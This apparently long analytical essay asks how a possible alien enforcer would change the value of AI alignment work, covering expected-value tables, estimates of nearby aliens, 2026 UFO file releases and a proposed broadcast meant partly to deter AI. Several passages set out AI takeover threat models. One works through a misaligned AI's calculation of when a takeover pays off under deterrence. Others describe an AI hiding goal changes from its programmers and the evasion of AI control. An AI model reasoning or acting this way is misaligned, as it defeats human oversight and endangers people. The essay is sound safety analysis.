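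Greenblatt also thinks that moderate disagreements about how many people a takeover would kill shouldn't change most people's actions much. In the model, this is reasonable for someone who gives the cosmos a lot of weight, because with no enforcer, raising *s* from 0.1 to 0.9 reduces that person's stakes only from 11,090 to 11,010. Under a total ban, the same change reduces them from 90 to 10, because the stakes would then depend almost entirely on the fate of survivors.

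The value of *D* depends on what would happen to the space if nobody from Earth used it. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards*, an essay on how alien civilizations might affect priorities in AI safety, assumes that a misaligned AI would produce nothing of value. The AI's expansion would still do harm by taking resources from aliens who might have used them well.

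The essay estimates that other civilizations would eventually take 84 percent of the resources that a civilization from Earth would have used, and supposes that they would create about 90 percent as much value with each unit. On these figures, leaving the space to others would preserve about 75 percent of the expected value of expansion from Earth. That expected value includes the possibility that the civilization expanding from Earth is misaligned, so the essay in effect assumes that aliens fail at alignment about as often as humans do.

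In its optimistic scenario, humans have a 50 percent chance of solving alignment, and an aligned civilization always expands into space. A misaligned AI expands only half the time, so two thirds of the civilizations that expand from Earth are aligned. Three quarters of two thirds is one half, so leaving the space to others would be worth half as much as aligned settlement by humans. In the pessimistic scenario, humans have a 1 percent chance of solving alignment, and the same calculation gives about 1.5 percent.

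How much containment reduces the stakes depends on these estimates. Suppose aligned settlement is worth 11,000 more than misaligned settlement, as in the table. In the optimistic scenario, *C* and *D* are each 5,500, and containment reduces the stakes from 11,070 to 5,570. In the pessimistic scenario, *D* is only about 163, and containment reduces the stakes to about 10,907. Containment is worth more to someone who is optimistic about alignment because they also expect neighboring aliens to use the space well.

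This calculation gives value created by aliens the same weight as value created by humans. A reply in the essay's discussion argues that an impartial person should treat what only aliens value the same as what only humans value. Someone who rejects this would assign *D* a lower value and *C* a higher one.

The effect of a total ban also depends on how long it lasts. According to Ord, the radius of the region we can affect is shrinking by about one light-year per year, so about three more galaxies move permanently out of reach each year. A ban lasting a million years would therefore reduce the region's volume by only about 0.02 percent. If both people and AI could expand freely afterwards, the stakes for someone who counts everything would be about 11,068, compared with 11,070 without a ban.

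A ban lasting a billion years would reduce the reachable volume by about a sixth. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have cut off the Milky Way and its 54 companion galaxies from everything else, so a ban lasting that long would put the rest of the universe out of reach. These figures assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, that travellers move at close to the speed of light and that nobody else takes the space while they wait. The result of 70 in the table therefore requires a permanent or nearly permanent ban.

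### When retaliation raises the stakes on balance

Adding retaliation to an existing ban raises the stakes by *r*(*sH* + *B*), or 17.5 with these numbers. But the ban may already have lowered the stakes, so they are not necessarily higher under a ban with retaliation than with no enforcer.

If the enforcer stops only misaligned expansion, the stakes are higher than without an enforcer when

(1 − *s*)*H* + *C* + *r*(*sH* + *B*) > (1 − *s*)*H* + *C* + *D*,

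which simplifies to

*r*(*sH* + *B*) > *D*.

Under a total ban, *C* disappears from the left-hand side, so the condition becomes

*r*(*sH* + *B*) > *C* + *D*.

For someone who values only Earth, the right-hand side of both conditions is zero, so any chance of retaliation raises the stakes, provided that the takeover would have left something worth preserving.

The cosmic values in the table lead to the opposite conclusion. The left-hand side is 17.5, compared with 1,000 for the selective enforcer and 11,000 for the total ban. Even certain sterilisation would raise it only to 35. If everyone were sure to survive a takeover with their future intact, it could reach 105, the full value of Earth, which is still far below both figures.

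For someone who gives the cosmos a little weight, whether enforcement raises or lowers the stakes can depend on the type of ban. Suppose a person gives it 1 percent of the weight used in the table, so *C* is 100 and *D* is 10. The stakes are 180 without an enforcer, 187.5 with a selective enforcer that retaliates half the time, and 87.5 with a total ban and the same chance of retaliation. With these numbers, retaliation raises the stakes on balance only if the weight is below 1.75 percent for the selective enforcer or about 0.16 percent for the total ban.

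The condition also depends on what the AI would leave on Earth. If the takeover itself destroyed all other life, *B* would drop out of the retaliation term, which would fall from 17.5 to 15. If the takeover killed every human but left other life unharmed, the term would be only 2.5.

### Why lower stakes can be bad news

Under a total ban, a rescuer that succeeds half the time raises the value of failure from 35 to 70. Success is still worth 105, so the stakes fall from 70 to 35.

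Suppose that an enforcer with a total ban destroys Earth half the time, whether or not alignment succeeds. The expected value of success falls from 105 to 52.5, and that of failure falls from 35 to 17.5. The stakes are 35, as they were with the rescuer, but both futures are worse.

To compare humanity's overall prospects, we also need the chance, *a*, that alignment succeeds. The expected value of the future is the value of failure plus *a* times the stakes. The table uses *a* = 0.5 and assumes a total ban throughout. Its last row describes an enforcer that does nothing about AI on Earth but protects people from other dangers, such as nuclear war, and so doubles *H*.

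| What the enforcer does on Earth | Success | Failure | Stakes | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 105 | 35 | 70 | 70 |
| Rescues humanity after half of failures | 105 | 70 | 35 | 87.5 |
| Sterilises Earth after half of failures | 105 | 17.5 | 87.5 | 61.25 |
| Destroys Earth half the time in either case | 52.5 | 17.5 | 35 | 35 |
| Protects humanity from other dangers | 205 | 65 | 140 | 135 |

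The stakes are the same under the rescuer and the indiscriminate attacker, but humanity's prospects are two and a half times as good under the rescuer. The protector improves both futures but doubles the stakes, because people have more to lose when their civilization would otherwise last longer.

The stakes are the value of improving the odds of success. If the enforcer does nothing on Earth, raising the chance of success by one percentage point adds 0.7 to the expected value of the future. With either the rescuer or the indiscriminate attacker, it adds 0.35. A project that achieved this improvement while immediately reducing value by 0.5 would therefore be worthwhile only if the enforcer does nothing on Earth.

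The word "stakes" is also used in other ways. Baumann (2024), in *What's A(t) Stake?*, distinguishes event-stakes, knowledge-stakes and action-stakes. Russell (2017), in *How Much is at Stake for the Pragmatic Encroacher*, examines the theory that people need to be more certain of something to know it when more is at stake. He finds that this theory works only if the stakes are the ratio of the loss from acting on a belief if it is false to the gain from acting on it if it is true.

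Russell describes a person choosing between two boxes, one of which contains £1, and someone else facing the same choice with £1,000. In both cases, the cost of choosing wrongly equals the benefit of choosing correctly, so the ratio is one to one. He admits that it seems more natural to say that more is at stake when there is more money.

The indiscriminate attacker has a similar effect. It halves the difference in value between success and failure, though success is still worth three times as much as failure. The smaller difference could make alignment work not worth doing if it requires a fixed sacrifice today. But if all the gains and losses from a decision would come after the possible attack, the attacker would halve them all and leave the best choice unchanged.

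### A threat that never ends

The indiscriminate attacker in the table gets only one chance to destroy Earth. If it remained nearby and might attack in any century, the stakes could fall much further.

*High risk, low reward*, a philosophy paper on the value of preventing human extinction, provides a way to calculate the stakes. Its simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, here called *q*. Humanity survives the first *i* centuries with probability (1 − *q*)^*i*, so the expected value of all future centuries is *v*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 percent per century, and 999 centuries if it is 0.1 percent.

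Suppose humanity would otherwise face a risk of 0.1 percent per century, and the enforcer adds an independent 1 percent chance of attack each century. The value of the future falls from 999 centuries to about 90, a reduction of 91 percent. If any survivors of a takeover would face the same threat, the stakes for Earth fall in the same proportion, from 70 to about 6.3. A small risk repeated every century can therefore do more damage than a single attack with a 50 percent chance of destroying everything.

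The paper uses this model to argue that preventing extinction is not necessarily more valuable when the risk is high. Reducing the current century's risk by a tenth of a percentage point is a hundred times more valuable when the risk per century is 0.2 percent than when it is 20 percent. In the more dangerous world, if humanity survives this century, it will probably go extinct in one of the next few anyway. Successful alignment would likewise be worth less if aliens were likely to destroy humanity soon afterwards.

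The effect is larger if each century would be more valuable than the last, as might be the case while humanity was settling space. In one version of the model, a century's value grows with the square of its distance from today. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 49,950 times the value of the present century if the risk is 0.2 percent, but only 4.5 times if it is 20 percent. An enforcer that allowed expansion but might attack at any time would therefore greatly reduce the stakes for people who hoped to settle space.

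Humanity could face high risk today and still have a long future if it is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period of a few centuries after which the risk falls to a very low level. *High risk, low reward* considers this possibility but questions whether there is good evidence for it. An enforcer would create such a period if it attacked only civilizations about to build their first superintelligence, but not if it never stopped regarding humanity as a threat.

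## How likely an enforcer is and how much a small chance should count

The calculations so far assume that an enforcer exists. To apply them to the actual stakes of alignment, we need to know roughly how likely that is. One starting point is Vinding's estimate of the chance that advanced aliens are on or around Earth.

### An estimate of about one in a thousand

In *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens*, Vinding gives a 10 percent chance that at least one advanced civilization could have reached Earth by now if it had wanted to, counting a scattered network of probes as a civilization. If there is one, he puts the chance that it is here at 10 percent. Multiplying the two gives a 1 percent chance that such a civilization is here, before considering what people have or haven't seen around Earth.

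The first figure reflects two reasons to think we are alone. Astronomers see no sign of advanced life anywhere, and many of the steps that led to intelligence on Earth seem to have happened only once. Vinding replies that the Milky Way may have 300 million habitable planets, and a crude extrapolation suggests there may be 20 trillion within 300 million light-years, so even a very rare sequence of events could have happened on one of them. Some steps may also have happened only once on Earth because the first species to take them kept others from doing the same.

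The sky could look empty even if an enforcer exists, since life might be unusually common in our own galaxy, or advanced civilizations might be hard to see. Vinding gives at least a 5 percent chance that the sky would look roughly as it does even with one advanced civilization for every hundred large galaxies. We also see distant galaxies as they were hundreds of millions of years ago, perhaps before anyone there had built anything visible.

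For the second figure, he asks whether humans would send probes to other planets with life and keep them there if they could. He thinks a chance of roughly 10 percent seems reasonable, partly because the information would be valuable.

Vinding then considers what people would see if aliens were here. He gives a 60 percent chance that the aliens would be clearly visible, a 30 percent chance that people would see them occasionally and a 10 percent chance that they would leave no trace. If there are no aliens here, he puts the chance of seeing nothing truly unusual at 98 percent. Supposing that people have in fact seen nothing truly unusual, the probability of aliens near Earth is

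(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.001.

The lack of any trace therefore reduces the probability from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

Vinding's figures imply a very different probability, about 17 percent, if people have occasionally seen truly unusual objects. He puts the chance of such sightings without aliens at about 1.5 percent, to allow for secret human aircraft and other explanations. He leans towards the view that such sightings have occurred, largely because of incidents such as the one US Navy pilots from the carrier *Nimitz* reported in 2004.

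He warns that all these numbers are rough and that his case depends on the arguments behind them. He also accepts that someone could defend a prior a few orders of magnitude lower. If the prior were 0.01 percent, the probability after seeing no trace would be about one in 100,000.

These estimates are only for the presence of aliens, who might not intervene if an AI took over. If half of the civilizations that might be here would stop a misaligned AI, the chance of an enforcer near Earth would be about one in two thousand. The overall chance of an enforcer would be higher, because one could also be based farther away.

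### Whether we should expect quiet rulers

Vinding also makes an anthropic argument, which starts from the fact that we exist as observers. Quiet expansionists, unlike grabby aliens, let new civilizations develop up to a point, so a universe with more quiet expansionists would contain more civilizations at humanity's stage.

Under the self-indication assumption, which Finnveden used to estimate how common civilizations are, a universe is more probable the more observers like us it contains. If a quiet universe and a grabby one start out equally likely, but the quiet one contains a hundred times as many observers like us, the quiet one becomes a hundred times as probable as the grabby one. The rival self-sampling assumption also gives some support to Vinding's model. In a universe with both quiet and grabby aliens, most civilizations like ours would be in quiet territory, so ours probably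 would be too.

Vinding cautions that anthropic arguments are notoriously hard to interpret and that this one compares only a few simple models. Vinding also acknowledges that it does not show that quiet expansionists are likely in absolute terms. If travel between stars were impossible, for instance, young civilizations would also develop undisturbed, so the argument would give little reason to believe in quiet rulers rather than no rulers.

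Another difficulty is that humanity seems to have appeared early in the universe's history. Hanson and his colleagues explain this much as Soares does, by supposing that grabby aliens will soon leave no room for latecomers. Quiet expansionists would leave room, at least at first. Vinding replies that humanity may not be early, depending on which stars can support life, and that quiet expansionists might stop tolerating new life once they met a rival.

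One reader of Vinding's argument objected that quiet civilizations might expand more slowly because they could not use most of a star's energy without becoming visible, so faster, grabbier rivals would take most of the space. Vinding doubts that staying quiet would slow expansion much, since both kinds of civilization might be able to travel as fast as physics allows.

Someone who accepts the self-indication assumption has a reason to put the chance of quiet aliens above one in a thousand. How far above depends on which other models they consider and how many observers would exist under each.

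### The case for leaving aliens out

Yudkowsky thinks people can mostly ignore the possibility of alien visitors. He argues that known physics would allow aliens to watch Earth with robots the size of bacteria, so they would not need large vehicles. In his view, aliens who wanted to hide would succeed, and aliens who wanted neither to hide nor to help would already have harvested the Solar System for matter and energy.

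Vinding replies that aliens might usually hide but occasionally accept being seen, for example to test how people react. This dispute matters more for interpreting UFO reports than for judging whether an enforcer exists, because an enforcer could act without anyone having seen it before. Yudkowsky's argument allows for aliens who hide perfectly. Someone who accepted Vinding's figure of one in a thousand could take Yudkowsky's side of his UFO bet and expect to make money.

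Vinding notes that aliens who had harvested the Solar System would have left no humans, so any aliens here now must be more restrained. But this does not make their presence likely. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that aliens reached Earth long ago, and that nine in ten such civilizations would have harvested it. That gives a 9 percent chance of harvesters, which human existence rules out, and a 1 percent chance of restrained aliens. Dividing that 1 percent by the remaining 91 percent gives a chance of about 1.1 percent that restrained aliens are here.

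Vladimir Nesov raises a similar objection based on the absence of darkening stars, which is already a difficulty for the rescue view. He argues that an enforcer would have to leave nearly all the cosmic resources it controls unused. A civilization that wanted a star's energy could surround the star with collectors, which would block its visible light and give off heat as infrared radiation. Ellery (2025) notes in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that searches with two infrared space telescopes have found no such structures. Ivliev cites a separate infrared survey that found no obvious case of a galaxy dominated by a civilization using energy on this scale.

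We might see no such activity in distant galaxies because their light takes so long to reach us, but that doesn't explain why we see none in our own. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so an enforcer that had been using its stars for millions of years should be visible by now. The motives for restraint that Vinding suggests would have to outweigh the value of nearly all the energy from those stars for a very long time.

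Nesov's objection makes quiet enforcers less likely but doesn't rule them out. If one exists, it would be more likely to impose a total ban than a selective one, because a civilization that left almost all of its own stars unused would probably not let humans use them.

### Searching for probes

An enforcer might still have left detectable machinery in the Solar System. Ivliev argues that an old civilization with self-sustaining industry in space would need few resources to send out small probes and would have good reason to do so, if only to preserve its knowledge in case of disaster. Even if it expanded quietly, we might therefore expect to find probes, traces of mining or other small artefacts nearby. He thinks the best explanation for their apparent absence is that no such civilization arose close enough to reach us.

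Ivliev prefers this explanation because the alternatives seem to require many civilizations to hide or show restraint. That objection works well against a universal agreement to stay hidden, but less well against a single early civilization that prevents the others from spreading. He accepts that undetected probes remain possible, and his paper contains no new observations.

How strong this evidence is also depends on how thoroughly people have looked, and Ivliev considers searches for alien artefacts underdeveloped. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a probe is in the Solar System, and that it would be equally likely to be in any of a hundred places. Searching one of them and finding nothing lowers the chance only to 0.99 percent.

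Ellery suggests where to look for signs of a self-copying probe. It might have mined asteroids, but the traces would be hard to distinguish from the effects of natural processes. The Moon might offer clearer evidence, because any nuclear reactors a probe built there could have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium. Ellery also suggests that a probe might have buried artefacts on the Moon in exchange for the resources it used, where only a technologically capable civilization could find them. An obvious gift would be a universal constructor, a machine able to build almost anything, including copies of itself, but an enforcer worried about self-copying machines would probably not leave one for humans to find.

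These are proposals for a search, not results. Ellery also describes models of galactic settlement in which Earth could lie in an unvisited region surrounded by alien civilizations. He doubts that self-copying probes would leave such a gap. If he is wrong, an enforcer could exist without having anything near Earth.

### What the 2026 UFO files showed

In May 2026, the Pentagon released a first batch of 162 files on UFOs, including diplomatic cables, FBI documents and transcripts from NASA missions, according to KSL's *Pentagon begins releasing new files on UFOs*. MeriTalk's *DOD Releases Seventh Batch of Declassified UAP Files* reports that the total had reached 478 by the seventh release in October. An eighth release followed on November 20.

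Some of the cases are strange, but the data behind them are poor. The main case in the seventh release was a matte-black triangle that federal agents reported seeing over a secure site in the western United States. F-NEWS's *Was Experten und Skeptiker aus der siebten UFO-Tranche machen* notes that the files contain no radar data or photographs of the object, and that the two agencies' accounts disagree about its speed and how long it was visible.

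The eighth release did include radar data. Origo's *A Pentagon olyan titkos tervet őrzött, amely mindent megváltoztathat az ufókról* (2026) describes eight detections by a civilian air traffic radar in 2023, all within 84 seconds and at altitudes of about 17 to 21 kilometres. If they came from one object, it was travelling at 2,650 kilometres per hour or more, but the Pentagon found too little data to establish that they did.

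The same release contained a contractor's 2009 plan for an underground bunker to store unusual materials and tissue samples if the company ever obtained any. There is no public evidence that anyone built it.

The Pentagon office that investigates UAP reports says it has found no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings or technology (Brown, 2026, *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*). Hundreds of cases remain unresolved. Officials use "unresolved" when they have too little evidence to identify something, not when they suspect aliens, according to *US Department of war releases seventh batch of UAP documents* (The News International).

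Many UFO reports came from places where the US military was operating. KVIA's *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026) suggests that this is mostly because the Pentagon sends its best sensors there. Avi Loeb, a Harvard astrophysicist who takes the possibility of alien technology seriously, said the released data were not enough and called for better sensors at the reported locations.

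Armed forces with thousands of aircraft and sensors would collect many unexplained reports even if no aliens existed, so these files should change the estimate only slightly. If the presence of aliens made such files twice as likely, a probability of one in a thousand would rise to about two in a thousand. Justifying Vinding's 17 percent would require sightings that mistakes, faulty data and human aircraft would rarely produce. The files do not rule out an enforcer either, since one that hid well would not appear in them.

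### Weighting the stakes

Let *p* now be the chance that an enforcer exists, *S*₀ the stakes without one and *S*ₑ the stakes with one. The expected stakes are

(1 − *p*)*S*₀ + *pS*ₑ.

This assumes that whether alignment succeeds is no evidence about whether the enforcer exists. The table applies the formula to the earlier figures. The first column of results gives full weight to the cosmos, and the other two count only Earth. All three assume a total ban.

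| Chance of an enforcer | Cosmos included, enforcer only bans expansion | Earth only, enforcer retaliates half the time | Earth only, enforcer rescues half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,070 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.001 | 11,059 | 70.02 | 69.97 |
| 0.01 | 10,960 | 70.18 | 69.65 |
| 0.1 | 9,970 | 71.75 | 66.50 |
| 0.17 | 9,200 | 72.98 | 64.05 |

If the chance of an enforcer is one in a thousand, none of the figures changes by more than about 0.1 percent. If it is one in ten, the stakes for someone who counts the cosmos fall by about 10 percent, from 11,070 to 9,970. In the last row, which uses the probability implied by truly unusual sightings and treats any aliens present as enforcers, the stakes fall by only 17 percent.

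Placing a higher value on the cosmos would not change these percentages much. A total ban can remove almost all of the stakes, but only if the enforcer exists, so the expected proportional reduction is about *p*. People who disagree greatly about the value of distant galaxies should therefore agree that a small chance of a total ban reduces the stakes by only a small proportion.

For someone who counts only outcomes on Earth, the chances of retaliation and rescue change the stakes in opposite directions. Rescue would have twice the effect of retaliation, so the two would cancel if retaliation were twice as likely.

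A small chance could matter more if the enforcer made success vastly more valuable. Suppose it would share its territory with an aligned humanity, making the stakes a thousand times as large. A one-in-a-thousand chance of such an enforcer would roughly double the expected stakes. But an equally speculative enforcer might prefer to share its territory with a misaligned AI. Letting a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominate a decision is a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Here there is little evidence for either payoff, so we have no good reason to let one dominate the other.

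### Two opposed wagers

Vinding describes a reason to concentrate on futures that humans control, even for someone who thinks aliens are probably present. If powerful aliens are already here, they will probably control the long-term future and humans may have little influence over it, so our choices would make more difference in futures we control.

*Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens* also gives the opposite wager. Any aliens here already have power on a cosmic scale, whereas humans may never acquire it. Influencing the aliens even slightly could therefore matter more than trying to shape a human future that might never happen. A small group of people might also have little influence over humanity's descendants, but find it easier to influence aliens who were paying close attention and willing to change their minds.

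Humans could have that influence by giving the aliens evidence about how other civilizations behave. If humans were willing to cooperate, the aliens might expect more cooperation from civilizations they met later. Vinding does not assume that this would be good, since preparing for conflict might be better if those civilizations were much worse. He does not endorse the second wager, but thinks it deserves consideration.

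Which wager matters more depends on how likely aliens are and how much influence we would have in each case. Suppose that, if there are no aliens here, humanity has a 10 percent chance of eventually controlling a cosmic future, and that this future would be as valuable as one controlled by aliens. If the chance that aliens are here is one in a thousand, we would need about a hundred times as much influence over them as over humanity's future for the second wager to outweigh the first. If the chance is one in ten, we would need slightly less influence over the aliens than over humanity's future.

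A hundredfold advantage seems unlikely. People can directly affect the laws, institutions and AI systems that their descendants will inherit, but they could affect hidden aliens mainly by setting an example. That example would matter most if the aliens had seen very few other civilizations, and little if they had already watched a thousand.

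## What would change in alignment priorities

Alignment researchers can try to prevent a takeover, to make a misaligned AI less deadly to the people living under it, or to keep such an AI from spreading into space. If no alien enforcer exists, anyone who cares what happens beyond Earth has reason to want all three. An enforcer would do some of this work itself and make other parts more urgent, depending on how it responded to a dangerous AI.

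### How the priorities would shift

If people knew that an enforcer would contain any misaligned AI, they could stop looking for ways to keep such an AI out of space and work on human survival instead. Research on giving AI a weak but durable concern for living people would become more important, because a slight motive might be enough to make an AI spare them. Preventing AI takeovers would remain the main task for everyone except people who worry mostly about the harm AI could do in space.

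An enforcer that sterilised Earth when an AI launched its first probes would make the launch a catastrophe for everyone who had survived the takeover. Developers would then want AI that refuses to expand or copy itself even after every other safeguard has failed. They might train a preference for staying out of space into each system from the start. That preference might remain if alignment failed, and people could remove it later if alignment succeeded and the system let them correct it.

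This plan is weak because any AI that took over would be one whose training had already gone wrong. Lukas Finnveden has raised the same doubt about the hope that an AI trained to be kind would stay kind after a takeover, since its developers would also have trained it not to disempower humans. A wish to stay in the Solar System might be simpler to instil than a full set of human values, but it would have to survive the AI's changes to its own design, and every copy would need it. It would also have to prevent the behaviour that the enforcer attacks. Staying in the Solar System would not help if the enforcer attacked any AI that improved itself.

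A preference for staying in the Solar System could even hurt survivors of a takeover, because an AI with that preference would have more use for Earth, just as an AI behind a blockade would. Training AI to have this preference therefore makes most sense for someone who thinks retaliation is fairly likely and expects many people to survive a takeover.

If aliens banned everyone from Earth from settling the galaxy, priorities would shift towards the near term, as Vinding suggests in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens*. If nearby aliens had already largely decided how to run the long-term future, people could do little to change it, but they could still help those alive now. He finds it somewhat ironic that believing in aliens could lead altruists back to common-sense priorities.

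Alignment priorities would shift only slightly while aliens remain unlikely. Suppose someone expects a project to do 99 units of good in the distant future and one unit in the next few decades. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a total ban lowers the expected distant benefit to about 98.9 units. The near-term benefit would outweigh the distant benefit only if the chance of a ban were above about 99 percent.

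A near-term focus would not necessarily draw people away from alignment either, because a takeover would harm people alive today. People could then compare alignment with preventing pandemics or reducing poverty by their effects on Earth. A ban that began at the edge of the Solar System would still allow a very long and populous human future, which would justify some long-term planning.

### Whether it matters who settles the space

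Maxime Riché reaches different priorities by considering aliens who compete for space but enforce nothing. His Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that other civilizations would eventually claim most of the resources that a civilization from Earth would have taken. His Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that those civilizations would, on average, create about as much value per unit of resources as one descended from humans. If both are true, little value is lost when humanity never expands into space. Riché concludes that people who care about the far future should worry less about whether any civilization expands from Earth and more about whether one that does is aligned.

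*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* is the source of the 84 percent used earlier for the share that other civilizations would take. That figure is its best guess, and its conservative estimate is 64 percent. Both rely on a form of evidential decision theory, which treats a person's choice as evidence of what similar people elsewhere will choose. This gives more weight to crowded universes, as does Finnveden's point about copies of us making the same decision.

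Civilizations are assumed to be similar mostly because there is little evidence that they differ. Riché thinks nobody knows enough about the far future to say whether human ancestry makes a civilization better or worse than average. The earlier figure of 90 percent as much value per unit is his slightly conservative guess, and he gives an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 25 and 200 percent.

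One critic objected that people can steer humanity's future but not an alien one, and that the best futures are far better than middling ones. Riché replied that his hypothesis is about the average value of civilizations, not how much anyone can influence them. That defends the hypothesis, but the objection still gives people a reason to want humanity to survive, since they can't improve its future if it dies out. An astrobiologist objected that intelligent aliens might not be conscious, in which case space left to them could contain no conscious experience.

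Another reader asked whether the argument would make it acceptable to release a misaligned AI, since that also hands the future to something other than humanity. Riché answered that misaligned AIs were not among the civilizations whose average he was estimating, and that releasing one would be strongly negative. Because such an AI would take space from aliens, he gives new importance to what he calls "Plan B" work, which tries to keep AI out of space if alignment fails, for example by training it not to expand beyond its home, an approach discussed above as a defence against retaliation.

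The table gives Riché's results for the optimistic scenario used earlier. Aligned expansion is worth 1, and the figures measure how quickly effort on each kind of work increases the expected value of the future. He assumes that effort has less effect on a probability that is already close to zero or one.

| Kind of work | If leaving space to others preserves nothing | If it preserves 75% of the expected value of expansion from Earth |
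|---|---|---|
| Preventing extinction from nuclear war and pandemics | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Keeping a misaligned AI out of space | 0 | 0.12 |
| Making sure that a civilization expanding from Earth is aligned | 0.22 | 0.22 |

If Riché is right about other civilizations, preventing extinction loses three quarters of its cosmic value, and keeping misaligned AI out of space becomes more than half as valuable as alignment. The calculation leaves out the value of the people a war or pandemic would kill, so it gives no reason to stop protecting them.

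### What an interdict would do to Riché's conclusion

A selective interdict would already achieve what Riché recommends. If the enforcer stopped every misaligned AI at the edge of the Solar System, any civilization that expanded from Earth would be aligned, or at least acceptable to the enforcer. "Plan B" work would add nothing, because that outcome would already be certain. Earth's effect on the rest of the cosmos would then depend on whether humanity survived and solved alignment at all, which is the question Riché wanted people to move away from.

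Successful alignment would also add less value to the cosmos. In the optimistic scenario, space left to aliens is worth 0.5. A failure of alignment is worth 0.25 on average, because the misaligned AI takes the space half the time and creates nothing with it. Success is therefore worth 0.75 more than failure. If an enforcer contained the AI, failure would be worth 0.5 and the difference would fall to 0.5. If the enforcer held every civilization to the same rule, all the aliens who settled the space would be aligned too. If they still took 84 percent of it, the difference would be about 0.25.

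The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis assumes that whoever claims the space will use it, but quiet expansionists might claim nearly everything and leave it empty. If they still let an aligned humanity settle there, preventing extinction would regain the value it loses in Riché's model, because no one else would use the space in humanity's place. If they banned all settlement, no civilization would ever expand from Earth, so there would be no point in trying to improve the kind of civilization that does.

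An interdict would also remove a worry Riché raises about AI control, the practice of limiting what an untrusted AI can do. An early misaligned AI might be able to kill everyone but be too weak to survive afterwards and leave Earth. Stopping it could give a more capable misaligned AI time to appear and spread through space. Riché thinks it unlikely that control research does harm overall for this reason, but he does not rule it out. If an enforcer would contain the later AI anyway, letting the earlier one destroy humanity would bring no benefit beyond Earth, and control research could help keep people alive without this downside.

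### Warning aliens in order to influence an AI

People might also try to use the possibility of an enforcer to change how an AI behaves. In November 2025, James Miller and Turchin proposed a broadcast partly for this purpose in *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*. They would ask aliens to distrust code and machine designs from Earth until the aliens had verified that no misaligned AI was in control.

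The message would also propose that aliens treat an AI from Earth better if it had treated its makers well, and that humans do the same for any AI the aliens created. An AI that expected to meet other civilizations would then have a practical reason to keep people alive and give them decent lives. Even if no alien received the message, it would become part of the text that developers use to train AI.

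Miller and Turchin would send the warning with existing transmitters, such as those of NASA's Deep Space Network, and might aim first at the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away. They think aliens on nearby stars probably know about Earth already, while distant ones would gain more time to prepare. If Andromeda's inhabitants refused to run the AI's code, the AI would have to send ships, which at 90 percent of the speed of light would arrive about 280,000 years after the warning.

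Readers raised many objections:

- Few aliens could benefit. They would need to be advanced enough to receive the signal but not yet advanced enough to know about the danger, a period that might last only a couple of centuries.
- The signal might be too weak. One reader asked whether a civilization with our technology at the nearest star could even receive it, and what the equipment would cost. Turchin replied that advanced aliens would have larger receivers, but he gave no detailed calculation.
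- Aliens might not understand it. The proposal mentions CosmicOS, an artificial language designed for this purpose, but Turchin knew of no tests of whether people without a guide could decipher it.
- It could invite an attack, or give aliens the idea of building a superintelligence themselves.
- An AI that knew about the warning might hurry to expand before anyone could prepare.

Miller and Turchin name two more drawbacks of sending a message to Andromeda. Aliens might distrust Earth even if humans later solved alignment, and the public might take AI safety less seriously if its advocates were messaging aliens. Miller and Turchin think the message is unlikely to provoke an attack, because life on Earth has long been detectable and humans would almost certainly have built a superintelligence by the time anyone responded.

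The best answer defenders give to many of these objections is that the broadcast is really meant for the AI, which is why Turchin wants it to be public. A critic replied that the broadcast would then be unnecessary, since old civilizations could already be monitoring Earth and the AI could work that out on its own.

The critic seems right that sending a message provides no new evidence of hidden enforcers near Earth. The warning could influence an AI mainly by reducing what it expected to gain from distant civilizations. How much that matters depends on what the AI wants. Suppose an AI would get 1 unit of whatever it values by leaving humans in charge, 100 by taking over and nothing if an enforcer destroyed it. It should attempt a takeover whenever the chance of destruction is below 99 percent. Halving the value of a takeover would lower that threshold only to 98 percent. If a takeover were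 worth 2 units, however, the threshold would be 50 percent, and reducing the value to 1.5 would lower the threshold to 33 percent. Deterrence therefore works best on an AI that has little to gain from taking over.

The proposed rule of reciprocity could help under more kinds of enforcement, because it would give an AI a reason to spare humans even if the enforcer only contained it, as long as the AI hoped to get better terms by doing so. But the AI would have to believe that powerful aliens would adopt a rule suggested by the species it had just overthrown. The message could do harm if the enforcer was deciding whether to strike Earth before anyone finished building a superintelligence, because it would reveal that humans expected to lose control.

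People could make a similar appeal without a transmitter. *Message to Any Future AI*, an earlier essay, assumes that AI will read everything people have written about it. It gives future AI several reasons to let humans live, including a mutually beneficial deal that would also cover aliens and later versions of the AI. Written arguments avoid the costs of a broadcast, but they still work only if an AI finds them convincing.

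### Keeping aliens out of an AI's thinking

Deterrence requires an AI to think about aliens, but some AI safety researchers have considered building early systems that never do. To predict what a distant superintelligence would do, an AI might have to simulate one in detail. If the simulated mind were hostile, it might manipulate the AI simulating it. The AI might also come to believe that it was in a simulation that the alien mind controlled.

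Blackmail is another possibility. An AI might work out that an alien superintelligence would do something terrible unless it adopted the alien's goals, then change its own goals and hide this from its programmers. A very detailed model of an alien civilization might also contain minds capable of suffering. No known task for a limited AI requires it to consider distant superintelligences, so on this view its designers should prevent it from doing so if they can.

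Paul Christiano found this concern unconvincing. He thought AI safety researchers should demand stronger support for ideas that sound crazy, because advancing weak ones makes it harder to persuade people of real dangers. Yudkowsky replied that he was worried about a system with great computing power that was safe only because its designers had limited its goals. Such a system could contain a smaller mind without those limits. He agreed that this was not a danger to emphasise to people who already had trouble taking AI risk seriously.

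The conflict with the broadcast is partly a matter of timing. Designers might be able to keep an early system built for narrow tasks from thinking about aliens. An AI capable of seizing Earth would probably think about them anyway, and only such an AI would need deterring. But a warning meant for the later system would also reach the earlier ones if developers trained them on it.

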